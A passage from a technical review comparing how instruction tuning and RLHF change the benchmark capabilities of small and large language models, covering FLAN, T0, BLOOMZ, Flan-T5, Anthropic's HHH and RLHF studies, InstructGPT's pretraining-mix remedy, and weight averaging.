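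Muennighoff and colleagues also tuned mT5, a multilingual version of T5, at five sizes from 300M to 13B. Masked pretraining leaves mT5 unsuitable for testing before tuning, so its gains are unknown. After tuning, however, the 13B model (mT0) outscored the 176B BLOOMZ on several tests. With English prompts, it scored 81.4 against 72.5 on XCOPA, a multilingual version of COPA, and 70.5 against 60.1 on XWinograd, though it scored lower on entailment, 48.2 against 53.0. They attribute mT0's higher scores to its encoder–decoder design with masked pretraining and to its longer pretraining, on 1 trillion tokens against BLOOM's 366 billion.

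### Google's 2022 recipe: 1,800 tasks and mixed prompts

In 2022, Google returned to instruction tuning with a much larger collection of tasks. It tuned PaLM, a decoder-only model, on more than 1,800 of them (Wei and Tay, 2022, *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute*). FLAN and T0 had been trained only on prompts without worked examples. The new training data mixed prompts with and without examples, and some answers included a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the final answer. Tuning the 540B PaLM took 0.2% of the computation used to pretrain it.

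Wei and Tay report that, for PaLM tuned at 8B, 62B and 540B parameters, both more parameters and more tuning tasks improved the average score over four sets of unseen tests. Their chart has no printed values, and they don't discuss how the gain from tuning changed with size, so their claim about parameters is only about final scores.

The same recipe applied to T5 produced Flan-T5, in five sizes from about 80M to 11B. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of the number of tasks by tuning each size of T5 on random subsets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and on the full set. Every subset included the same eight familiar tasks, and MMLU was the held-out test.

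Each doubling of the number of tasks raised MMLU scores by roughly the same amount. Only the smallest model, with about 80M parameters, reached its best score before the full set of more than 1,800 tasks. The next largest, with about 250M, was still improving at the full set. This is further evidence against the idea that learning 40 tasks uses up the capacity of an 8B model.

On familiar tasks, though, scores peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined. Larger models peaked later and declined less, which suggests something like a capacity limit. FLAN's small models had shown the opposite pattern, improving on familiar tasks and getting worse on new ones. The decline might also have a simpler cause, since each familiar task may have made up a smaller share of the training in a larger mixture.

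This experiment measures the effect of adding tasks to a model that already has some tuning. It doesn't include an untuned T5, so it can't show whether the first eight tasks helped or hurt.

### What each part of the recipe contributed at 3B

Longpre and colleagues also removed parts of the recipe one at a time, using the 3B T5. They compared the results with those of the same model tuned on older collections. The table shows scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 tasks on which PaLM had done worse than human raters.

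| Tuning data for the 3B T5 | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | BBH, zero-shot | BBH, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full 2022 recipe | 50.3 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 39.3 |
| Without few-shot prompts | 47.3 | 38.7 | 27.6 | 30.8 |
| Without chain-of-thought data | 47.5 | 46.9 | 18.2 | 30.0 |
| Without reversed tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 | 18.4 | 24.2 |
| Without balancing the sources | 45.4 | 45.8 | 15.1 | 24.3 |
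| FLAN's 2021 data | 41.4 | 34.8 | 28.1 | 28.3 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 35.6 | 31.1 | 10.4 | 15.6 |

Including few-shot prompts alongside zero-shot ones in the tuning data added 13.7 points to the few-shot MMLU score and 3 points to the zero-shot score. The researchers had expected training on both types to lower performance on each, especially for a small model. Making just 5% of the prompts few-shot could improve zero-shot results considerably, and the best mixtures contained anywhere from 10% to 90% few-shot prompts. On zero-shot BBH, however, the model did slightly better when its tuning had included no few-shot prompts.

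The 3B model tuned on FLAN's 2021 data scored 41.4 on MMLU without examples in the prompt but only 34.8 with them, presumably because tuning had fitted it to prompts that contain just an instruction. A researcher who compared base and tuned models with few-shot prompts could therefore find a loss that came mostly from the format of the tuning data.

The number of tasks is a poor guide to results unless the tasks are well chosen. Without its reversed tasks (such as writing a question to fit a given answer), training on the 2022 collection gave hardly better zero-shot MMLU results than training on FLAN's 62 datasets. Training on Super-Natural Instructions, an earlier collection of about 1,600 tasks, gave worse results than either. Projects count tasks differently, but Super-Natural Instructions has more than FLAN by any reasonable count.

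The row for FLAN's 2021 data comes closest to testing directly whether those data harm small models. After tuning on them, the 3B T5 scored 41.4 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. An untuned T5 of this size probably scores near chance, as the 11B version did on most of T0's tests. If so, the data helped a model less than half the size of the one they had hurt. The comparison isn't exact, because MMLU is multiple-choice and the full 2021 collection includes question-answering data that Wei and colleagues held out of their size test. Still, it suggests that the model or the testing method is a more likely cause of the loss than FLAN's data.

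### A tuned 3B model ahead of a tuned 175B one

For comparison, Longpre and colleagues quote results for OPT-IML, a decoder-only family tuned on about 2,000 tasks with both zero-shot and few-shot prompts. Its number of tasks and mix of prompts are much closer to those of Google's 2022 recipe than to FLAN's.

| Model | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | BBH, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3B | 50.3 | 52.4 | 39.3 |
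| OPT-IML-Max, 30B | 46.3 | 43.2 | 30.9 |
| OPT-IML-Max, 175B | 49.1 | 47.1 | 35.7 |

Within the OPT-IML family, increasing the parameter count nearly sixfold added 3 to 5 points, yet the 3B T5 beat the 175B model on all three measures. These are final scores without a baseline for either family, so they don't show which model gained more from tuning. They do show that a smaller tuned model can beat a larger one from a different family, although the larger model usually wins.

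The 3B T5 probably did not outscore a 175B model on MMLU before tuning, but tuning may not account for all of the gain. Masked pretraining may give a model skills that show up only after it learns to answer questions.

### Which differences from FLAN matter

The experiments differ from FLAN's size test in several ways at once:

| | FLAN size test | T0 | BLOOMZ | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Decoder-only | Encoder–decoder | Decoder-only | Encoder–decoder |
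| Pretraining task | Next token | Masked text, then next token | Next token | Masked text, then next token |
| Tuning data | About 40 datasets | 39 datasets | T0's data, extended to 46 languages and code | More than 1,800 tasks |
| Worked examples in tuning prompts | No | No | No | In some |
| Test prompts for the base model | Designed for GPT-3 | Same as for the tuned model | Same as for the tuned model | No base model in the ablations |

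The ablations separately vary the number of tasks, the mix of prompt types and the number of prompts per dataset. All three affect the final score, but none seems necessary for a small model to gain. T0 improved with about as many datasets as FLAN and no worked examples, and BLOOMZ also learned without them. The prompt-mix ablation covers only the 3B model, so it can't show whether mixed prompts help small models more than large ones. Wei and colleagues didn't print how many points their 8B model lost, so there is no way to tell whether a 3-point improvement would have reversed the loss.

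These experiments don't separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining. BLOOMZ shows that small decoder-only models can gain from instruction tuning, but no experiment here compares decoder-only and encoder-decoder models after the same pretraining and tuning. Muennighoff and colleagues let BLOOM read the whole prompt in both directions during tuning, as an encoder does, and saw no improvement. That may only mean that tuning is too late to introduce such a change.

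Some evidence suggests that the pretraining task matters on its own. Wei and Tay describe a short extra stage of training for PaLM that included filling in missing text and left the model's basic design unchanged. On a test of detecting sarcasm, ordinary models were near chance until they were very large, but the retrained PaLM did well above chance even at 8B and 62B. A small model that gains such abilities from a different pretraining task may also benefit more from instruction tuning. Google combined the extra stage with instruction tuning in a 540B model, which did better than with either alone, but Wei and Tay don't report this combination at 8B.

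The amount of tuning also differed greatly, and none of these ablations isolates its effect. FLAN's runs covered about 0.25 billion tokens. BigScience used 250 billion tokens over 270 hours of computing for all its T0 experiments, and one T0 run took 27 of those hours, which suggests about 25 billion tokens, or 100 times FLAN's amount. The BLOOMZ models were tuned on 2 to 34 times as many tokens as FLAN. T0 and BLOOMZ also used the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) with the best validation score, whereas the FLAN paper gives one fixed number of steps for every model size. Small models may first learn narrow rules and need much longer to learn anything general, but nobody tested this by tuning FLAN's 8B model for longer.

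A direct test of whether model size explains FLAN's result would tune a decoder-only model of about 8B parameters, such as the 7.1B BLOOM, on the seven task clusters from FLAN's size test. It would vary the length of tuning and compare the base and tuned models on both the prompts designed for GPT-3 and the plain instructions. If tuning lowered scores only when it was short, or only on one set of prompts, FLAN's result would have more to do with the experiment's settings than with model size.

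## Anthropic's assistants, 2021 and 2022: small models lost capability and large ones gained

Anthropic found that small and large models differed much as they had in FLAN, though it used other methods to change their behaviour. In a 2021 paper, its researchers gave models a long prompt or trained them to act as if they had read it. In a 2022 paper, they used RLHF. Both papers tested the same seven model sizes, and the second is the usual source for the claim that alignment training makes small models less capable (an "alignment tax") and large ones more capable (an "alignment bonus").

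### A long prompt, and models trained to imitate its effect

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) studied decoder-only models with 13M, 42M, 197M, 810M, 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters. They trained every size on 400 billion tokens, about 10% of them Python code.

To make a model act as an assistant, Anthropic's researchers put 14 invented conversations in front of the user's text. The assistant in these conversations is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote the 4,600-word prompt before they had any tests to optimise it for. The researchers call it the HHH prompt, for helpful, honest and harmless.

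The prompt takes up most of the 8,192 tokens that these models can read at once and leaves only about 1,500. The researchers therefore also trained models to behave as if the prompt were there, a method they call context distillation. Its loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is ordinary text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The loss is zero when the trained model, without the prompt, gives the same probabilities as the original model gives with it.

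This differs from training on the text of the prompt itself. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model trained on the list becomes more likely to produce such lists, but gains no particular tendency to begin with 64.

In practice, the 52B model was the teacher for every size. The researchers ran it with the prompt on a mixture of pretraining text and Stack Exchange questions, stored the probabilities of its 50 most likely tokens at each position, and trained all seven models to match them. The distilled 810M model therefore learned from a model 64 times its size, so any change in its scores may come from the larger teacher as well as from the prompt.

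### Lambada and programming showed different patterns

Lambada tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage of fiction. The prompt and context distillation both lowered scores slightly, and the drop did not depend much on model size. The official version of the test has odd spacing and punctuation, and tidying it up changed scores much more than the prompt did.

The programming tests were HumanEval and a version of QuixBugs that, like HumanEval, asks the model to write a Python function. Askell and colleagues used models they had trained on a further 100 billion tokens of Python. The HHH prompt made the smaller models do significantly worse on these tests and the 13B and 52B models do noticeably better.

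Askell and colleagues presume that the prompt confused the small models in the programming test. The small models can't have lost the ability to program, because the test compared the same models with and without the prompt, and no training took place in between.

The extra Python training may have made this worse. The researchers take the large models' improvement as a sign that they could still process the English in the prompt after training on so much code. Small models may have lost more of that ability, and the prompt's 4,600 words of conversation would then mostly distract them.

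The task is also worded differently in the prompted version, where a user asks for help with a function and the assistant answers that it has tested the code and knows it to be correct. A large model might then write the kind of code that usually follows such a claim. The comparison can't separate the effect of this wording from that of the 14 conversations.

Lambada may have shown no gain because its passages, like FLAN's sentence-completion tasks, are already text to be continued.

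### How Anthropic collected preferences and trained on them

Bai and colleagues then trained the same seven sizes with RLHF. They recruited American crowdworkers, who could ask the models for help with any task that involved text. Early on, about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check facts. They also dropped any comparison in which the worker had expressed only the weakest level of preference.

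The answers came from three kinds of model, nearly all with 52B parameters:

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, showing the best of several answers (usually 16) according to a preference model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models already trained by RLHF | 22,000 | None |

Most of the experiments use only the first two rows, about 140,000 comparisons in all.

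The preference models, which score the answers, had an extra stage of training between ordinary pretraining and training on the crowdworkers' judgements. They learned to rank pairs of texts from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, for example by picking the answer with more votes. Askell and colleagues had collected about 8 million such pairs, which would have been too expensive to buy from crowdworkers.

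Each policy began as a context-distilled model. Reinforcement learning then used 137,000 prompts from the crowdworkers' conversations and another 369,000 written by a large language model given about ten good examples. Answers could be up to 128 tokens long.

The drift penalty had a weight of 0.001, so it typically came to less than 0.1 points of reward. A 0.1-point lead raises an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to only 52.5%. Anthropic also didn't mix pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, a step OpenAI took with InstructGPT to limit capability losses.

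### The average over seven benchmarks

Bai and colleagues compared the RLHF models with their base versions on seven tests:

| Test | Task | Prompt lists the answer choices |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Questions in 57 subjects | Yes |
| ARC-Easy | Science questions | Yes |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder science questions | Yes |
| OpenBookQA | Science questions | Yes |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a description continues | No |
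| Lambada | Predicting the last word of a passage | No |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | No |

On zero-shot tests, RLHF lowered the average score of the small models and raised that of the 13B and 52B models. Bai and colleagues call the small models' losses "severe", but they plot the averages without printing the values. As with FLAN, the direction of the changes is therefore clearer than their size.

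The two largest models improved on every test except TriviaQA. FLAN had improved greatly on that test, so tuning doesn't necessarily make a model worse at trivia. The training data or the prompts may explain the difference.

Another possible cause is that RLHF narrows a model's output. Bai and colleagues point out that a tuned model concentrates its probability on fewer answers, so a rigid test may accept only answers the model would rarely give. A low score could then reflect a change of style more than a loss of knowledge, in both small and large models.

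With worked examples in the prompt, the 13B and 52B RLHF models only matched their base versions, so the zero-shot gains seem to come mostly from answering better when the prompt has no examples. The few-shot result is stronger evidence that RLHF didn't damage capability, because examples bring the base model closer to its best performance and RLHF still didn't lower the average.

This is good evidence that Anthropic's recipe caused no broad loss at 52B. Bai and colleagues go a little further. They ask whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models and answer with "an almost-categorical no". One of their own measurements is an exception. RLHF made models trained on Python worse at predicting the text of Stack Overflow answers, although it made them better at telling popular answers from unpopular ones. They attribute the worse predictions to training for a goal other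 than predicting text. This loss probably matters little in an assistant.

The baseline for these tests was the plain base model, so the measured change includes the effects of context distillation as well as reinforcement learning. Distillation had already slightly lowered Lambada scores for models of every size, so it may account for some of the small models' loss.

### Listing the answer choices

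On some tests, scores jump suddenly as models get larger. Bai and colleagues attribute the jumps to listing the answer choices in their prompts, which they found tended to help large models and hurt small ones. They call the resulting impression of a sudden leap "arguably misleading".

If the base and tuned models got the same list of choices, the list alone can't explain why one scored higher, but it can still distort the measured gain. A small model that is only guessing on a multiple-choice test has almost no room to score lower, as the untuned BLOOM models showed. Four of the seven tests list the choices. If a small model's scores on those four stayed at chance, a loss of 7 points on each of the other three would lower the average by only 3 points.

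Listing the answer choices could also affect the size at which a loss turns into a gain. Suppose a 13B model can only just use the listed choices, and does so unreliably. A little tuning might raise its score well above chance. The loss would then turn into a gain at the size where models start to handle multiple-choice questions, which may not be the size where tuning stops doing damage. Results without the lists, for base and tuned models of every size, would show how much of the reversal depends on them.

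### The same reversal in programming

The same pattern appeared on HumanEval, which doesn't use answer choices. Bai and colleagues applied their usual RLHF to models that had been trained further on Python. The human feedback and the reinforcement learning prompts contained no significant amount of code, but RLHF still lowered pass@1 for smaller models and raised it for larger ones. The researchers suggest that the large models had become better at following instructions in general.

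They left out the 3B code model because they couldn't get its reinforcement learning to run stably. The neighbouring sizes are 810M and 13B, so the change from loss to gain on this test could happen anywhere in that sixteenfold range.

Anthropic checked whether the 52B result depended on how it sampled the answers. RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, so it might reduce the chance that at least one of many attempts is right. The researchers tried ten combinations of sampling settings and kept each model's best score for each number of attempts. The RLHF model scored higher at every number tested, from 1 to 100. They ran this search only for the 52B models, so some of the small models' loss might disappear with better settings.

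The improvement at 52B was modest. Giving the untuned code model an HHH prompt with a couple of programming examples worked slightly better than RLHF. When the prompt contained buggy code, the RLHF models did no better than the models they started from. These results make it more likely that RLHF helped bring out an ability the large model already had than that it taught the model to program, and a good prompt could do the same.

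BLOOMZ had the opposite pattern on HumanEval, where the smallest model improved and the largest got worse. Together, the results show that the effect of size on this test can go either way, though they don't directly contradict each other because the two projects used different models and training methods.

### Small models trained on judgements of a large model's answers

Bai and colleagues found that RLHF helped large models and hurt small ones, but they raise a possible caveat. A preference model trained on comparisons of 52B models' answers should be most accurate on similar text, such as the answers of a 52B policy. A small policy writes differently, so the rewards it receives are probably less reliable.

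Training on the feedback improved even models less than a fiftieth the size of the 52B one, as judged by the crowdworkers. Like FLAN's small models, they got better at what they had been trained to do and worse at other things.

But the small models' training was less stable. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to the mismatch between the small models' answers and the 52B data, and they had to cut some runs short. They trained the larger models for longer because those runs were more robust, so the results at different sizes reflect different amounts of training.

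It is unclear which way this biases the comparison. Less training should normally do less damage, so shorter runs are a poor explanation for the small models' losses, but an unstable run can do a lot of damage quickly. The extra training may also account for some of the large models' gain. Bai and colleagues describe their search for good training settings as rudimentary and expect more experience to improve the results.

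The caveat about 52B data would be fairly easy to test. Crowdworkers could compare answers from the 2.7B model, and researchers could use those comparisons to train a preference model and a 2.7B policy. If most of the capability loss went away, the cause would be the source of the feedback rather than the number of parameters.

### Forgetting as an explanation

Bai and colleagues think forgetting helps explain their results. They cite earlier studies in which larger models learned more effectively from further training and lost less of what they already knew. Askell and colleagues had also suggested a link between forgetting and the alignment tax. Neither paper tests the idea directly, but a later section covers experiments that do.

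Forgetting is a plausible explanation for the loss after RLHF, particularly because the penalty for drift was so small. It can't explain the 2021 programming result, where small models did worse with only a prompt and no training. An unfamiliar kind of conversation can evidently confuse small models and produce the same pattern as forgetting. Some of the loss after RLHF might have a similar cause, if the tuned small models misinterpreted the tests.

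The 2022 paper also offers a more general version of the explanation, that large models can learn many skills without one interfering with another. This gets some support from an experiment on the preference models, which had to learn to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness, two goals that often conflict. When the researchers made the harmlessness data count ten times as much in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the 13M model but by only 1.5% for the 52B model. However, the models learned both skills at once, so the experiment doesn't test how well they keep an old ability while learning a new one.

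### The figure of 10 billion parameters

In their discussion, Bai and colleagues write that models with "less than about 10B parameters" incur an alignment tax. The nearest sizes they tested on either side were 2.7B, which they count among the models that lost capability, and 13B, which gained, so the change could come anywhere between the two.

In FLAN's size test, the change came between 8B and 68B, a range that overlaps with Anthropic's from 8B to 13B. The overlap is weak evidence of a threshold near 10B, because it depends heavily on which sizes each laboratory tested, and the training methods were quite different. Instruction tuning also improved 3B models in the T0 and BLOOMZ studies, so 10B is not a minimum size for tuning to help.

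Later work still cites the 10B figure. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists a capability loss below about 10B parameters and a gain at 13B and 52B among the known effects of scale, along with a loss on Lambada that didn't vary with size. Canale notes that most comparisons of this kind cover only two to five sizes from one model family. Anthropic tested seven, but only two were above the point where the loss became a gain.

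Canale also points out that parameter count is an ambiguous measure of capability, because the amount of training text matters too. Anthropic's models were all trained on 400 billion tokens, so these experiments don't show whether training a model of a given size on much more text would make it behave like one of Anthropic's larger models.

Bai and colleagues warn that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. Their results justify the warning, whatever caused the reversal, because a team with nothing larger than the 2.7B model would have concluded that RLHF makes models less capable.

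Extrapolating from large models to small ones is just as risky. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum essay, quotes the paper's large-model result to support the idea that alignment training can improve performance. The zero-shot results at 13B and 52B support that reading, but it would be a mistake to expect the same from a 3B model trained this way.

Later experiments with Anthropic's published comparisons have found losses in smaller models. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) used OpenLLaMA-3B, an open base model, sampling several answers to each prompt and training the model on the one with the highest reward. It reports a substantial and consistent alignment tax. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the helpfulness comparisons and reports 5.35 points of forgetting, with a final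 average of 71.5 on five general tests. That model had already received instruction tuning and preference training, so the result doesn't measure a gain or loss relative to a base model.

Both results fit the idea that this training reduces capability in models below 10B parameters, but they are weak evidence that size is the reason, because a 13B or 52B model might have lost just as much under the same training. Both experiments also used Anthropic's comparisons, so the small models were again learning from judgements of answers that mostly came from a 52B model.

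## InstructGPT, 2022: capability losses and a change of recipe that reduced them

In March 2022, a month before Anthropic's RLHF paper, OpenAI published results for InstructGPT at 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters. OpenAI also found that RLHF could lower scores on standard tests. But the scores of its largest model, which was more than three times the size of Anthropic's largest, fell too, and on average fell the most. Ouyang and colleagues then changed the training recipe and reversed most of the decline.

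### The same three steps at each size

Each InstructGPT model began as a GPT-3 model of the same size and went through three steps:

1. **Instruction tuning** on answers written by about 40 contractors. For reinforcement learning, the researchers prepared a version that saw these answers only twice and had 10% pretraining text mixed in.
2. **Reward modelling** on the contractors' rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. A single 6B reward model served all three sizes, because training a 175B one could be unstable.
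3. **Reinforcement learning** on 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers. Each policy wrote 256,000 answers, and the drift penalty had a weight of 0.02, 20 times Anthropic's.

Models of every size used the same reward model and learned from the same number of answers, so the comparison is fairly clean. The learning rates are a weaker point because the researchers could try only two for the 175B model.

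### Losses at every size

The table shows how scores changed from GPT-3 to the RLHF model trained with the original recipe. The first four rows give accuracy, the next three give F1 (the overlap between the model's words and those of a reference answer), and the last gives BLEU. The averages are simple means of the eight rows and don't appear in the paper.

| Test | Zero-shot, 1.3B | 6B | 175B | Few-shot, 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
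|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuations) | −4.2 | −2.7 | −3.8 | −2.0 | −0.6 | −3.2 |
| WSC (coreference) | +9.6 | +1.9 | −5.7 | +3.8 | −5.8 | −14.4 |
| RTE (entailment) | −4.7 | +9.1 | +14.1 | +2.1 | −9.7 | +9.7 |
| SST (sentiment) | +22.5 | +20.4 | +2.2 | −4.8 | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | −3.1 | −0.6 | −8.0 | −4.2 | −1.2 | −9.4 |
| SQuAD (questions on a passage) | −6.6 | −11.2 | −20.6 | −10.8 | −10.0 | −17.8 |
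| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | −3.0 | −7.6 | −14.5 | −3.8 | −3.0 | −7.5 |
| French to English | −10.8 | −9.8 | −14.8 | −9.7 | −5.5 | −13.4 |
| Average | 0.0 | −0.1 | −6.4 | −3.7 | −5.1 | −7.0 |

With few-shot prompts, the 175B model lost points on six of the eight tests and gained only on RTE, where the untuned 175B model had done worse than the untuned 6B one. Excluding RTE, it lost an average of 9.4 points, compared with about 4.5 for each of the smaller models. After RLHF, it scored below the 6B model on QuAC, SQuAD and translation, with or without examples in the prompt.

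SST makes the small models' zero-shot averages look better than they should. The untuned 1.3B model scored 59 on SST without examples in the prompt and 84 with them, so most of its 22-point gain after tuning probably came from learning what kind of answer the test required. WSC has only 104 questions, so changes of a few points on it mean little.

These results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's, in which the 52B model improved zero-shot and neither gained nor lost few-shot. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference. InstructGPT's largest losses came on tests that require a written answer, while most of Anthropic's tests were multiple-choice. But both laboratories used HellaSwag, where RLHF raised the 52B model's zero-shot score and lowered the 175B model's. The drift penalty probably doesn't explain the difference, since Anthropic's was weaker. OpenAI's use of a 6B reward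 model to train a 175B policy might have contributed, but its paper includes no run with a larger reward model.

### Mixing in pretraining text

Ouyang and colleagues' remedy was to keep training the model on ordinary text during reinforcement learning. The policy $\pi$ then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

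The bracket on the left is the usual RLHF objective, the reward minus the drift penalty. The new term is the log-probability that the policy gives to $z$, a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data. Pretraining maximised this same quantity. Plain RLHF corresponds to $\gamma = 0$, and the researchers chose $\gamma = 27.8$ for all three model sizes.

InstructGPT's training used eight pretraining passages for every answer the policy wrote, which doubled the training time. With only four, the model's loss on pretraining text often rose throughout the run.

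The following averages cover the same eight tests and again give the change from GPT-3.

| Training | Zero-shot, 1.3B | 6B | 175B | Few-shot, 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | +0.6 | −0.4 | −3.4 | −1.9 | −2.1 | −0.5 |
| RLHF | 0.0 | −0.1 | −6.4 | −3.7 | −5.1 | −7.0 |
| RLHF with pretraining text | +3.1 | +0.4 | −1.2 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +1.6 |

With few-shot prompts, the new recipe removed the average loss at every model size. The 175B model gained 1.6 points on average, but without the RTE test it would have lost 0.3. It beat GPT-3 by about 3 points on HellaSwag. On SQuAD, it matched GPT-3 when the prompt included examples but still scored 4.5 points lower when it didn't. It also still scored 3 to 5 points lower on translation.

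DROP recovered least. The 175B model's zero-shot score was 27.5 before tuning, 15.8 after instruction tuning alone, 13.1 after plain RLHF and 15.2 after RLHF with pretraining text mixed in. The instruction-tuned model still scored as well as GPT-3 when the prompt contained examples, so it had evidently kept the ability. F1 penalises extra words, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences may lose points for correct answers, and more pretraining text would not necessarily change that.

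In the few-shot row for instruction tuning, the 175B model lost only half a point, which suggests that reinforcement learning caused most of the loss at that size. This comparison is approximate because the instruction-tuned model in the table was trained for 16 passes over the contractors' answers, and reinforcement learning started from a different version.

### Why not a stronger drift penalty?

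At 1.3B, adding pretraining text reversed the losses on DROP and SQuAD once $\gamma$ reached about 20, with little loss of reward. A simpler remedy, strengthening the penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model, worked less well. Ouyang and colleagues tried this at the same size, with GPT-3 as the reference model and no pretraining text, and raised the penalty's weight as far as 2.0, 100 times its normal value. Scores on the two tests never fully recovered, and the reward fell significantly.

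A likely reason is that the penalty compares the policy with the original model only on answers to the reinforcement learning prompts. Those prompts were more than 96% English, so the policy could stay close to the original on them and still get worse at French. The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text.

The changed recipe did not always prevent capability losses. When the 1.3B model was trained for twice as long, its DROP and SQuAD scores started above GPT-3's but fell slightly below them.

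The remedy also worsened results on TruthfulQA, mainly for the smallest model. This benchmark consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows the percentage of answers that were both truthful and informative when the prompt included six worked examples.

| Size | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 19.3 | 52.4 | 28.5 |
| 6B | 18.6 | 57.4 | 46.4 |
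| 175B | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

Adding pretraining text removed most of the 1.3B model's improvement but little of the 175B model's. On this test, larger models gained more from tuning under both recipes, although on the other eight tests plain RLHF had lowered the 175B model's scores more than those of the smaller models. The relation between size and gain can therefore differ between tests, even within one set of models.

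### Better answers from models with lower scores

Contractors preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model's answers to those of the 175B GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. But the smaller model did much worse on benchmarks. With examples in the prompt, it scored 55.9 on HellaSwag, against 79.1 for GPT-3, and 58.3 on SQuAD, against 69.8. Mixing pretraining text into the training made little difference to the contractors' preferences, though it changed the 175B InstructGPT model's SQuAD score by 18 points.

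The benchmarks and the contractors' ratings measured different things. About 57% of customers' prompts were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues also tuned the 175B GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two datasets of benchmark-like tasks. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* argues that standard benchmarks don't measure usability, and that the alignment tax on usability has been "quite significantly negative" for most uses.

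The reward model learned from the same kind of judgement, so the contractors' preferences are not an independent measure of quality. But contractors who had produced none of the training data gave similar rankings, which makes it less likely that the models had learned only the tastes of a few people.

### Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF

OpenAI's remedy requires pretraining data, which many developers who start from someone else's model don't have. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, the study of OpenLLaMA-3B, tested a method that needs no extra data or training:

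$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters after instruction tuning, $\theta$ for the parameters after RLHF, and $\alpha$ for a number between 0 and 1. The method averages each parameter in the first model with the matching parameter in the second.

It is not obvious that this should produce a working model at all. The paper's explanation uses a simplified classifier that relies on $n$ features of its input, each of which fails with probability $p$. Its accuracy is $F\big((1-p)\sqrt{n}\big)$, where $F$ is an increasing function. If two such classifiers do similar tasks and share $n_o$ of their features, averaging them gives an accuracy of

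$$F\left((1-p)\sqrt{n}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2n}{n+n_o}}\right)$$

The extra factor is 1 when the classifiers share all their features, so averaging gains nothing, and about 1.41 when they share none, the same as doubling the number of features. A varied set of features is less likely to fail all at once. If the tasks are unrelated, the benefit disappears, because features for one task carry no information about the other.

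A language model's early layers should suit this method best, since most tasks can use the same basic representations of words. In a test, averaging only the first 8 of OpenLLaMA-3B's 26 layers raised both the reward and the reading comprehension score. This supports the explanation, although a real language model is far more complicated than the classifier in the theory.

For the 3B model, the paper plots its results without printing the values. Averaging all the layers gave a better trade-off between reward and test scores than nearly all the alternatives, including stopping early and a stronger drift penalty. Two 7B models that had been through DPO gained a little from a version of the method that uses a different $\alpha$ for each third of the network:

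| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 | Reading (F1) | Commonsense (accuracy) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| With averaging | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| With averaging | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

The paper doesn't report matching scores for these two models before DPO, so it is unclear how much of the original loss the averaging recovered. The paper acknowledges that averaging doesn't remove the tax entirely.

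They also tried OpenAI's remedy of mixing in pretraining text on the 3B model. It did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on commonsense and translation. However, they used at most four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, a ratio OpenAI had found too low in its own training.

Later studies disagree about how reliable averaging is. *MergeBench* (2025), which combined models specialised in different domains, found that merged models kept more of the base model's knowledge than models with continued tuning. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) concludes that merging "does not yet reliably mitigate forgetting". *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) studies mixing in pretraining text. It measures forgetting as the rise in a model's loss on pretraining text, which avoids the answer-format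 problem that complicates the DROP result.

### GPT-4's exam scores

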